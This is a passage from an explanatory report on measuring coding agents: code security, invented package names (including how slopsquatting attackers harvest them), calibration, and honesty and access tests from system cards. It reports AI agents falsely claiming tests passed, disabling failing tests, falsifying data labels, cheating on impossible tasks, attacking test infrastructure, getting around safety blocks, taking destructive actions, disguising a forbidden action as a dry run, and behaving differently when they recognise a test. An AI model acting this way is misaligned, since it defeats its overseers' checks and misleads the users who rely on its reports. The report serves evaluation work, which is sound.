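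Secure Code Warrior's more useful finding is that vague instructions to write secure code did little, while detailed rules cut the measured risk by up to 70%. The company sells such rules, but it reports that other people's rules worked as well. Academic results support the finding that vague instructions do little. When Peng and colleagues added a one-sentence security instruction to CWEval, the joint pass rate at one attempt rose by less than four points for three models and fell for a fourth. A published rate should therefore come with the security instructions the model received.

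Both companies benefit commercially from the conclusion that models need outside help to write secure code. In its announcement, Veracode recommends combining a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner, which also graded the code in its test. The figures may still be right, but a buyer should want an independent laboratory to repeat the tests with a different detector.

### Why the studies disagree

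The two companies rank some of the same models in opposite orders. Veracode puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 73% and GPT-6 Luna joint seventh with 66%. Secure Code Warrior gives Luna a mean risk of 19.4 and Opus 43.6, where lower is better. Opus cost $8.17 a run and Luna $0.10, so Opus may have written larger applications with more places for a flaw, but Secure Code Warrior doesn't explain in its announcement how it calculates risk.

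Results on cross-site scripting also conflict. In Veracode's test, an average of 18% of the code was secure, while Santos de Moura and colleagues found no insecure code among the working programs that OpenAI's newest flagship model wrote for the CWEval tasks on this weakness. The difference between old and new models explains part of the gap. The tasks also differ, because CWEval's descriptions are meant to make clear when data comes from a user, while Veracode deliberately gives the model little context and acknowledges that it may then be unable to tell which data needs cleaning. Veracode's test may partly measure how cautious a model is when it lacks information.

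Scanning and exploit testing agree on log injection. Veracode's scanner flags nearly all the code it checks, and CWEval's attacks succeed against nearly all the code they target, for almost every model. Agreement between a scanner and an exploit test on different tasks is much better evidence than either result alone. The fix is simple, since the program only has to remove line breaks from the input.

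Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* that studies of secure code use incompatible datasets and scanners, so nobody can fairly compare the improvements they report. They also ask whether models have learned to reason about security or only to avoid patterns that scanners recognise. Wu and colleagues reviewed 149 papers and found no standard security datasets and a heavy reliance on Python and toy problems. Until that changes, security rates are best compared within the same test, and the joint pass rate from an exploit test is the best single figure to start from.

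### Packages that do not exist

Most programs depend on packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish in a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Code models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist, usually with a plausible name.

By itself, such a mistake is a nuisance because the installation fails. It becomes dangerous when an attacker has already published a malicious package under the invented name, an attack known as slopsquatting. To find such names, the attacker asks a model many programming questions and collects the package names it invents. Publishing a package is free and requires only an e-mail address. When a developer later asks a similar question and the model gives the same name, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code. If a coding agent installs the package, as it did with the shop's mail library,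 there may be no person to notice that the name is unfamiliar.

Spracklen and colleagues published the first large measurement of invented package names in 2025, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that 19.7% of the packages recommended in that study were invented, with 205,474 distinct names. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%. The attack depends on the same name coming up again, so the researchers also reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. About 43% of the names came back every time, and 39% never did. Attackers want the names that come back every time, and an average rate doesn't show how many there are, so developers should also publish how often invented names repeat.

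Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models and got nearly 200,000 answers. He gives two rates. The rate per mention divides invented names by all the package names in the answers. The rate per answer divides the answers containing at least one invented name by all answers, including refusals and answers without usable code. The last column here leaves those out:

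| Model | Per mention | Per answer | Per usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini is the worst model by the first rate and the best by the second, because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and an empty answer can't contain an invented package. By the third rate, which counts only usable answers, it ranks in the middle. The third rate is the closest of the three to what a developer with a working answer needs to know.

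The definition of "invented" matters at least as much. In Python, the name a program imports can differ from the name of the package a person installs. For example, programs import `yaml`, but the package is called PyYAML. Churilov's earlier versions counted many such correct imports as inventions, along with some packages that were too new for his list. Correcting these errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Similarly, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that counting modules that come with Python as invented would raise the average rate of eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%. Both figures are much higher than Churilov's, partly because the study includes some very small models.

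A registry check can also accept a name that it should reject. Once an attacker has registered an invented name, the package exists, so a naive grader will mark the recommendation as correct just when it has become dangerous. Churilov avoids this by checking whether the package existed when the model produced the name. Even so, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries later removed.

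It is less clear how often attackers use this method. Of 2,282 package names that didn't exist when the models produced them, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others. But all five models produced 104 of the 2,282 names, so an attacker who registered one of those 104 could reach users of several companies' products.

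Churilov tested models without tools, and an agent that can search a package registry may do better. For agents, a more direct measure would be the share of installation attempts that name unregistered packages. Other languages need their own measurements. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) covers a wider range of languages, and *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examines Rust, whose packages are called crates.

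### Copied code, licences and leaked secrets

Models can also reproduce code from their training data, which is called recitation. This matters legally because most public code comes with a licence. Some licences require only credit. Others, known as copyleft licences, require anyone who distributes a program containing the code to release that program under the same terms, which a company selling closed software can't accept.

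To measure recitation, testers collect a model's outputs and search a large index of public code for matches. The recitation rate is the share of outputs with a match. The hardest part is deciding what counts as a match. Many programmers would write the same three-line loop independently, so the matching rule has to exclude short and conventional code. It also has to catch copies with renamed variables, which an exact search would miss. A developer should publish the matching rule and say which public code the index contained.

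How often a model recites existing code also depends on the prompts. Testers who supply the opening lines of a famous file are trying to make the model recite the rest, so they measure the rate under attack, which can't be used as the rate for ordinary requests.

LiCoEval, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues published in 2024, measures how often a model copies existing code and how often it names the correct licence when it does. Its threshold for copying comes from a study of how similar two functions must be before independent invention is no longer a plausible explanation. Of the 14 models tested, even the strongest produced code above this threshold in 0.88% to 2.01% of outputs. The licence measurement covers only those outputs, and most models did poorly on it, especially with copyleft code. At a copying rate of 1%, a test of 1,000 functions yields only about ten copies, so the licence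 result will be very imprecise unless the test is large.

Even a 1% chance of copying per function makes a copy likely in a large project. If each of 200 functions independently had that chance, the probability of at least one copy would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. The presence or absence of a match doesn't settle whether the shop has infringed a copyright, which is a question for lawyers.

The licences of installed packages are much easier to check. A program can list every package the agent added and compare its declared licence with those the project allows. The result to report is the share of added packages whose licence is forbidden or missing.

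One way a code model can leak secrets, such as passwords and access keys, is by reproducing real ones it memorised from public code. Testers can check for this by giving the model configuration files with the key removed and asking it to complete them. Most of the key-like strings it writes will be meaningless, so testers have to search public code for each one. Suppose 1,000 prompts produce 500 key-like strings, and 20 of them match real keys. The leak rate is 2% of prompts or 4% of key-like strings, and a report should say which it uses. Testers shouldn't check whether the keys still work, since that would mean logging in to a stranger's account.

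The second kind of leak exposes the shop's own secrets. An agent that needs the mail server's password may write it directly into the code, where everyone with access to the project can read it. The leak rate should include only tasks that require a secret, because otherwise an agent that mostly edits documentation would get an excellent score just because it rarely needs a password.

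## Measuring whether the model is honest about its own work

The shop's maintainer sees little of the agent's work beyond its summary. If the agent reports there that it never tested the reset page, she can test it herself. But if it reports that everything works, even falsely, she has no reason to look and will most likely merge the change. A model that often writes faulty code can still be useful if it reliably reports which code is faulty.

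### Stated confidence, on ten answers

Some of this reporting can take the form of a number, such as "90% sure that this works". A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. Here are ten invented answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
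| 30% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and results. Testers group the answers into bands of similar confidence, usually ten bands, and weight each band by the number of answers in it:

> ECE = sum over bands of (answers in band / all answers) × | share correct − average confidence |

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. The Brier score works on single answers instead of bands. It counts a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared distance from the stated confidence:

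> Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

At 90% confidence, each of the four correct answers adds 0.1² = 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. At 30%, the correct answer adds 0.7² = 0.49 and each of the four wrong ones adds 0.3² = 0.09. The total across the ten answers is 1.70, so the Brier score is 0.17. Zero is the best possible result on both measures.

Now suppose the model had stated 50% every time. Half of its answers are correct, so its ECE is a perfect 0, but its Brier score is 0.25, which is worse than before. The Brier score is the better guide here, because a maintainer who checked only the five answers with 30% confidence would find four of the five errors, whereas with a constant 50% she couldn't tell which answers to check. A developer should publish both measures and the table of bands behind them.

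ECE also needs a large sample. Five answers can be 80% or 100% correct but never 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error in this example.

### Confidence that code is secure

Early research on code models examined whether a model's confidence predicts that its code will work. Spiess and colleagues reported in 2024 that the models they tested were mostly poorly calibrated, and that rescaling the stated confidence to fit past results helped.

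*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, June 2026) extended the question to security. Three models wrote 36,000 programs for SALLM, a benchmark of 100 Python tasks with tests for both function and security. After each program, the researchers asked the model in a separate request how likely the code was to be secure. They also measured False Trust, the share of all programs that were insecure but that the model had rated at least 80% likely to be secure.

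| Model | Secure programs | ECE, all programs | ECE, working programs only | False Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12–15% | 0.46 | 0.29 | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16–17% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5–7% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 38.3% |

All three models were overconfident, but the ECE for all programs exaggerates the problem. The researchers told each model to assume that its code passed the functional tests, then counted every program that failed those tests as insecure. A model could therefore be penalized for a good answer to the question it was asked. The ECE for working programs avoids this mismatch and is about a third lower.

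False Trust is easy to misread because it is a share of all programs, not just the high-confidence ones. At one point, Siddiq and colleagues treat GPT-4o-mini's 33.9% as the share of its high-confidence programs that were insecure. The actual share must have been much larger. Only about 14% of all the programs were secure, so even if the model was confident about all of those, 33.9/(33.9 + 14), or 71%, of its high-confidence programs were insecure by the study's definition. The paper also gives a second set of False Trust rates for the same models and benchmark (16.9%, 9.6% and 9.0%), so the exact values are unreliable. Even at the lower rate of 16.9%, more than half of GPT-4o-mini's high-confidence programs were insecure.

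One method in the study achieved an ECE of almost zero by setting the confidence for each task to the share of the model's 20 programs that passed the security tests. But this confidence comes from the same test results it is supposed to predict. It is also the same for all 20 programs, so it can't help a user tell the secure ones from the insecure ones. Another method used the probabilities that the model assigned to each fragment of text as it wrote. Its ECE was about 0.8, because the probability of each fragment has little to do with whether the whole program is secure.

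The models were more overconfident about whether their code worked, with expected calibration errors (ECE) of about 0.57, 0.43 and 0.77. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that many insecure patterns are visible in the code itself, while a program can fail because of a missing library or a setting the model had no information about.

The researchers then gave the models 125 tasks from real projects in four languages. ECE rose to about 0.7 for all three models, and False Trust rose to between 70% and 83%. These tasks were larger than the earlier ones, and they also required the models to repair a known vulnerability instead of writing a new function. Many repairs failed to build and so counted as insecure. Siddiq and colleagues attribute 45–82% of the rise in ECE to these failed builds. Still, a developer who has measured calibration only on short exercises shouldn't claim that the model is well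 calibrated on whole projects.

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations old, so none of these rates describes a current flagship model. The study's advice is sound for any model. It recommends running the functional tests first, asking about function and security separately, and using the model's confidence to decide which code to review first rather than which to merge.

### Comparing the summary with the log

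Most agents summarize their work in plain words, without attaching a probability that it is correct. Testers can check the summary against the harness's own log of every command and result.

Testers first pick out the claims in the final message that the log can confirm or refute. For each one, they look for the latest relevant entry and decide whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it without support. Then they read the log for anything important that the message left out. For the password reset task, the comparison might look like this:

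| Summary | Log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | The tests passed in round 31, but the agent changed the reset page in round 44 and didn't run them again | Unsupported |
| "I confirmed that reset e-mails arrive" | The mail server refused the connection | Contradicted |
| "Links expire after an hour" | The code sets a limit of 60 minutes | Supported |
| (nothing) | The agent switched off a failing test in round 38 | Important omission |

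The failure rate depends on whether it is counted by claim or by summary. If a summary contains twenty claims and one is false, the rate is 5% by claim and 100% by summary. The rate by summary is closer to what the maintainer needs, since one false claim may be enough to make her merge bad code. Omissions have to count as failures too, or an agent could get a perfect score by writing only "Done".

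Reading logs takes time, and a grader may miss things in a long one. Testers can make grading easier by planting a fault themselves, for example by disabling a tool that the task requires, and checking whether the model reports it in its final message. The grader then knows the correct report in advance and is unlikely to make a mistake, but the test covers only that one kind of false report.

### The honesty figures in system cards

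OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of both kinds. The "coding deception" test measures how often a model's final message misrepresents its work, for example by claiming an action it didn't complete, a check it didn't run or background work that isn't running. OpenAI chose tasks that tend to provoke dishonesty, and cautions that the rates don't match those in production. It also left out the standard instructions against deception that its products include, so the results describe the model itself rather than those products.

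In the text of its card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra when both reasoned at maximum effort. In a slightly updated version of the test later in September, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was nearly eight times that of its successor GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna's was more than three times that of GPT-6 Luna. These are probably real improvements, but a ratio is hard to use without the underlying rates. Rates of 40% and 10% have the same ratio as 0.4% and 0.1%, but a team would treat a model with a 40% rate very differently from one with a 0.4% rate. The written description of the test also omits the number of tasks, which readers need to judge whether a difference could be chance. If each model did 100 tasks, chance could easily explain four failures against one, but not 40 against 10.

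The card's other honesty test shows how unstable such ratios are. The model gets a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. In the original card, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. After the update, OpenAI gave the rates as 77.8% and 1.6%, a ratio of about 49. Under various simulated time limits, Astra's rate was 2.5% to 3.3%, which would make the ratio 24 to 31. A change of one or two percentage points in the better model's rate can halve the ratio, so developers should report the rates.

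OpenAI's card also reports a test by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies deception by AI systems, and gives the counts for this one. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% intervals are 0.11% to 0.27% and 27% to 46%, so 100 runs of Sol were more than enough to establish the difference. But the runs all repeat one scenario, so they measure the rate precisely there and provide little evidence about false reports in other scenarios.

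In its April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead scores six kinds of behaviour from 0 to 10 on a set of more than 100 coding tasks, including whether the agent's claims rest on what its tools returned. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 all scored close to the maximum on honesty, so the tasks were too easy to separate them. Readers also can't convert these scores into a rate of false summaries.

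Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company. It found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than two in a million completions (single responses from the model) by earlier versions, and no clear case in the final version. The maintainer's task had about fifty completions, so if each dishonest one fell in a different task of that length, up to one task in 10,000 would be affected. The bar for "clearly dishonest" also seems high. Anthropic's main example is an early version that planted vulnerabilities in software it was examining and then presented them as discoveries, so a false claim that all tests passed might not have counted.

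The newer cards take the same approach. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on its automated behavioural audit. As Anthropic described the audit in April, one model puts another through about 2,300 simulated sessions and a judging model scores the behaviour. Failure to disclose bad or lazy work is one of several dozen measures. A higher ranking is good news, but the maintainer can't use it to work out how many summaries in a thousand would mislead her.

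### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

An agent may also produce work that looks finished because it passes the check, even though the agent hasn't done the task. This is called reward hacking. It is hard to measure how often this happens on ordinary tasks, where passing by cheating can look the same as passing through good work.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating with tasks that an honest agent should fail. It takes tasks from the existing benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and uses a model to alter the tests so that they contradict the request. For example, the request might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The agent's instructions give the request priority over the tests. An agent that follows these instructions will fail the tests, so the share of tasks an agent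 passes is its cheating rate.

The researchers altered the tests in two ways. A "one-off" change gives one test a wrong expected answer. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects something else, so no consistent program should pass both. The researchers checked each altered SWE-bench task by running the original human fix and an empty fix, and discarded the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

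This check can't guarantee that a task is impossible, as one of the paper's examples shows. The request is to make an error message name a missing attribute rather than the property that uses it, but the altered tests require one message to match both names. The original fix fails because its message contains only one, but an agent could write a message that contains both, which would arguably still satisfy the request. A pass is therefore very strong evidence of cheating but not quite proof, so testers should read a sample of the passes. The rate also excludes agents that tried to cheat and failed.

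GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the short, self-contained problems of LiveCodeBench, it cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks. These models are now old, and the study's findings about instructions remain more relevant than its cheating rates.

On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, a strict instruction to stop and explain any faulty test cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and OpenAI o3's from above 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt included an instruction to pass all tests, so some of the "cheating" under it was a reasonable response to contradictory orders. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording had a much smaller effect, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

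The harness may be part of the reason. The strict prompt told the agent to stop, but the harness kept returning failed submissions for another attempt. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by asking for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1 improved much less. A developer who publishes a cheating rate should therefore report what the agent was told to do about a faulty test and whether the harness let it do that.

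### 37.5% against 45.0%

Anthropic runs an impossible-task test of its own, which it introduced with Claude Opus 4.6. In the Mythos Preview card, it reports that the new model cheated less than all its predecessors. The rates appear in a chart, and *Reward Hacking*, a page of outside notes on the card, gives them as follows:

| Model | No added instruction | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
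| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |

Anthropic's description of the test doesn't include the number of problems or attempts. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per condition (with 15, 8, 18 and 15 cases of cheating), but also with 80 or 400.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. With 40 attempts, the interval around Mythos Preview's 37.5% would run from 24% to 53%, and the interval around Opus 4.6's 45.0% from 31% to 60%. The models would differ by only three attempts. Even in the best case for Mythos Preview, where it cheated only on problems on which Opus 4.6 also cheated, a three-to-nothing split would happen by chance one time in four, so 40 attempts would be too few to tell the models apart. With 400 independent attempts, the interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 14 points, and Mythos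 Preview would probably be better.

The gap is wider with the instruction, at 17.5 points. With 40 attempts, the totals alone would still give an interval of about −2 to 37 points for that gap. A problem-by-problem comparison might show whether the gap is real, but only Anthropic has the results needed to make one. The chart does include 95% intervals, and its caption fairly describes the rates as only "slightly lower".

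A similar test asks the model to work through a graphical interface, for example to forward an e-mail that doesn't exist. The model should tell the user that the e-mail is missing, and it is cheating if it writes a new one and forwards that instead. According to *Reward Hacking*, Mythos Preview cheated on 13.3% of these tasks, and on 3.8% when instructed not to. Opus 4.6 cheated on 24.0% without the instruction and 31.6% with it. The rise for Opus 4.6 may be due to chance, but it is a reason to measure an instruction's effect before relying on it.

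OpenAI's Astra card has a related test, built from the hardest problems in a cybersecurity benchmark. A model that can't solve a problem may try to get the answer by attacking part of the test's infrastructure. At maximum effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. The test counts attempted attacks as well as successful ones, so it avoids one weakness of ImpossibleBench. OpenAI warns that the absence of attacks on two planted targets is limited evidence of how Astra would behave in other situations.

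When a developer finds cheating in an ordinary benchmark, it also has to decide what to do with the score. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in Opus 4.6's multi-agent results on BrowseComp, a test of web research. It reran those problems with the leaked answers blocked, and the agents still got 8 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Rerunning the problems is fairer than marking them all wrong, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved them without it.

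### Mistake or deception

All these tests count false statements or illegitimate passes, and none directly measures intent. An agent might write "all tests pass" because it misread a long output or lost track of its last edit, or because it learned that such summaries earn approval.

The remedy for a false summary depends on whether the model was careless or misled on purpose, although the cause hardly matters for the maintainer's immediate decision. Rechecking the log will catch most careless errors, but a model that misleads on purpose may also hide the evidence. The Mythos Preview card describes a case in which an earlier version of the model had been told only to read. It issued a command that would have posted a comment on GitHub while printing a note that called it a dry run. When the system blocked the command, the model claimed it had been an accident. This behavior is hard to explain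 as carelessness, although one case doesn't show how often it happens.

Testers can check whether an agent's reporting errors mostly make its work look better. An agent that carelessly misreads its test results should sometimes report a failure that didn't happen. If its summaries report 10% of failed test runs as passes but only 0.1% of passed runs as failures, carelessness alone would be a poor explanation, though training could have produced this bias without anything like a plan to deceive.

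Another approach is to change the circumstances while keeping the task equally difficult. Apollo repeated its labelling task with prompts that explained the harm false labels would do, and Astra then produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. Astra could therefore do the task honestly, so the 17 earlier cases weren't due to a lack of ability. But the explanation may just have made the model more careful.

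The model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether a false report was intentional, but developers can't rely on it. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview during unwanted actions and regularly found patterns associated with concealment or breaking rules, even where the written reasoning gave no clear sign of either. Outsiders can't repeat that analysis without access to the model's internals. A developer should therefore publish the rate of false reports first and present any evidence about intent separately.

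### From chosen tasks to ordinary ones

A single model's rates can differ widely between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol hid the broken search tool in 77.8% of cases. When OpenAI re-ran the model on its employees' real coding tasks, the highest rate of misbehaviour in its chart was about 0.25%, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. In the Astra card, a similar exercise that also counted minor misbehaviour, such as overstated confidence or success, flagged 19.5% of tasks for Sol and 13.6% for Astra. Those flags cover every kind of misbehaviour, so the share involving false reports is smaller. Changing how severe misbehaviour must be to count can evidently affect the rate as much as changing the tasks does.

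As with any set of hard tasks, a team can use these rates only if it knows how often similar situations arise in its own work. If the shop ran twenty tasks a day and 1% of them had tests that contradicted the request, an agent that cheated on 37.5% of those would cheat about once every 13 days. The 1% is invented, but such conflicts may not be rare, since OpenAI's audits found overly strict or misleading tests in a good part of two well-known benchmarks.

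Low rates of misbehaviour in tests may also not carry over to real use, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo found signs that Astra recognised this in about half of its samples at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

Rates from monitoring real work avoid some of these problems but depend on how much the monitor catches. In ImpossibleBench, model-based monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor that catches 42–65% of cases reported a rate of 0.25% with no false alarms, the true rate would be about 0.4–0.6%. A developer can check its monitor like any other grader, by having people compare a random sample of the model's summaries with the corresponding logs.

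## Measuring what a coding agent does with its access

An agent that reports its work honestly can still do harm, for example by deleting a shop's customer records and then admitting it. Testers therefore have to measure what an agent does as well as what it reports, and they first have to decide which actions count as failures.

### Five failure events

The password reset task gives an agent several ways to misuse its access:

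| Failure event | Example | What testers have to decide in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | The agent empties the customer database to get a clean test | Which data and services the task allows it to change |
| Use of access nobody granted | It finds an administrator's password in a settings file and logs in | Whether finding the password counts, or only using it |
| Data sent out | It pastes customers' addresses into a public bug report | Which data the task requires it to send, and where |
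| Work beyond the task | It rewrites the login page as well | How far a sensible programmer would have gone |
| Obedience to injected instructions | A stranger's bug report tells it to e-mail him the reset links, and it tries | Whether a blocked attempt counts |

One action can belong in two rows. An agent that e-mails reset links to a stranger has obeyed an injected instruction and sent data out, so adding up the five rates would count it twice. A developer should publish each rate and the share of tasks with at least one failure.

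The hardest part is deciding what the agent had permission to do, because users rarely spell this out. OpenAI writes that misbehaviour in coding generally comes from eagerness to finish and from assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. If testers count only breaches of explicit prohibitions, an agent that makes this assumption will score very well. If they count everything the user didn't request, an agent will fail for installing a mail library that the task needs. OpenAI uses a standard between these two for serious misbehaviour. It counts an action if a reasonable user would probably not have expected it and would strongly object to it. People will disagree about some cases, so two should label the same sample independently, and the developer should publish how often they agreed.

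Explicit limits can greatly reduce how often an agent misuses its access. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (95% interval 9.5% to 15.2%). When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.1% to 1.4%). Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. A developer should publish the exact permissions in the agent's instructions, since a rate measured under strict wording doesn't apply when a maintainer gives brief, casual instructions.

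### What the test environment records

Testers should run these tests on a disposable copy of a shop rather than a real one. They give the copy invented customers, a simulated mail server and a simulated payment service, and set it up so that each failure leaves a record.

Before each run, testers save the state of the files, database and settings, then compare it with the final state to find changes the task didn't need. This comparison misses anything the agent deleted and then restored, so the harness also logs every command. Each account in the test environment has its own password, which lets testers see whose access the agent used. All outgoing traffic passes through a gateway that logs it, and the invented customer data contains unique markers that a program can search for. Exact searches miss data that the agent has summarised or reformatted, so a person should also check every message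 to a destination the task didn't require. To test for prompt injection, testers plant an instruction to do something that no honest version of the task would involve. If the agent does it, the planted instruction is almost certainly the cause.

The log should record attempts and successes separately. In September, OpenAI reran the test in which a model facing a nearly impossible cybersecurity problem can attack part of the test's infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%. GPT-5.6 Luna attempted it in 19.7% and succeeded in 9.9%. Sol succeeded in about nine-tenths of its attempts and Luna in half, so a test that counted only successes would give Luna credit for being less skilled.

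### The workplace test in the Astra card

OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplace applications for e-mail, messaging, browsing, project management and sales. The tasks are deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions about when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

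| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
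| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumvented restriction | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This is one of the more useful tables in any system card because it gives rates for separate failure events and for two setups. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes the same results by saying that Astra is "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take such actions. The size of the difference depends on the setup. Sol's overall rate is 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. The second ratio is the better guide for customers who keep the default.

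The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate, but it is unclear whether it helped Astra. Astra's overall rate fell only slightly, from 3.4% to 3.0%, two of its separate rates rose slightly, and the table doesn't include the number of runs. If the two conditions were independent samples, each would need about 15,000 runs for a 0.4-point difference to exceed its margin of error. A task-by-task comparison might need fewer.

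Sol's rate for unauthorised transactions is 38.0%, twice its overall rate. That would be impossible if every row used the same denominator, so each row presumably covers only the tasks where that outcome could occur. This is sensible, but it means a team can't judge its own risk from the top row. If the maintainer's agent orders supplies all day, the transactions row reflects her risk much better.

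Beside the failure rates, the table should also include how often each agent finished its task and how often it asked for approval. An agent that asks before every step would have failure rates close to zero on every row, but its user would probably soon start approving requests without reading them.

### What the agent does when something blocks it

In OpenAI's test of whether agents respect warnings, each run starts just after the agent has hit a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. The agent fails if it looks for another way to do what the barrier was meant to prevent. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

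These rates seem to conflict with the last row of the workplace table, where Sol circumvented a restriction in 0.4% of cases and Astra in none. The results probably differ because every run of the warnings test begins at a barrier, while an agent in the workplace test may never meet one, or may easily finish without getting past it. A reader who saw only the workplace table might conclude that Astra always respects restrictions.

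The 19% applies only to tasks where the agent meets a barrier. If, hypothetically, 5% of tasks had one, an agent doing twenty tasks a day would try to get around a barrier about once every five days. Most of these attempts might be harmless, since the test mainly covers low-stakes situations. OpenAI also ran the test without its product controls, many of which would plausibly stop such attempts.

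A related test begins just after a second model has blocked an action as unsafe. In the original card, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating much the same command, and Astra never did. In a slightly updated version, Sol's rate was 7.3%. Developers often revise their tests between releases, so they should rerun older models on the new version, as OpenAI did here. OpenAI built both this test and the warnings test after it had finished training Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to pass them.

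### Destructive actions in Claude Code

Anthropic has two tests of destructive behaviour, and the same models score very differently on them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another page of outside notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on the "destructive production" test, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 25.0% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 8.2% and Mythos Preview in 0.8%.

The second test uses sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, chosen because they contained destructive actions. A model takes over partway through a session, and testers check whether it does something destructive. Mythos Preview did so in 18–25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40–48%, depending on the condition. The exact values are uncertain because these ranges come from a chart caption, and another page of the same notes, *Claude Code*, gives about 15% for Mythos Preview and 40% for Opus 4.6 in one of the conditions.

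Mythos Preview is ten times less destructive than Opus 4.6 on the first test and two to three times less destructive on the second. Both figures are valid. The second test uses only situations that had already gone badly once, so its rates should be much higher, and the newer model may have improved most in less tempting situations. Even in these sessions, both models avoided destructive actions more than half the time, so testers who run a dangerous scenario only once can easily miss the danger.

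Newer models have replaced all three, but the public descriptions have become less precise. The summary in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as "much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions". That description would fit a fall from 8.2% to 0.8% or from 40% to 15%.

### Prompt injection and the number of attempts

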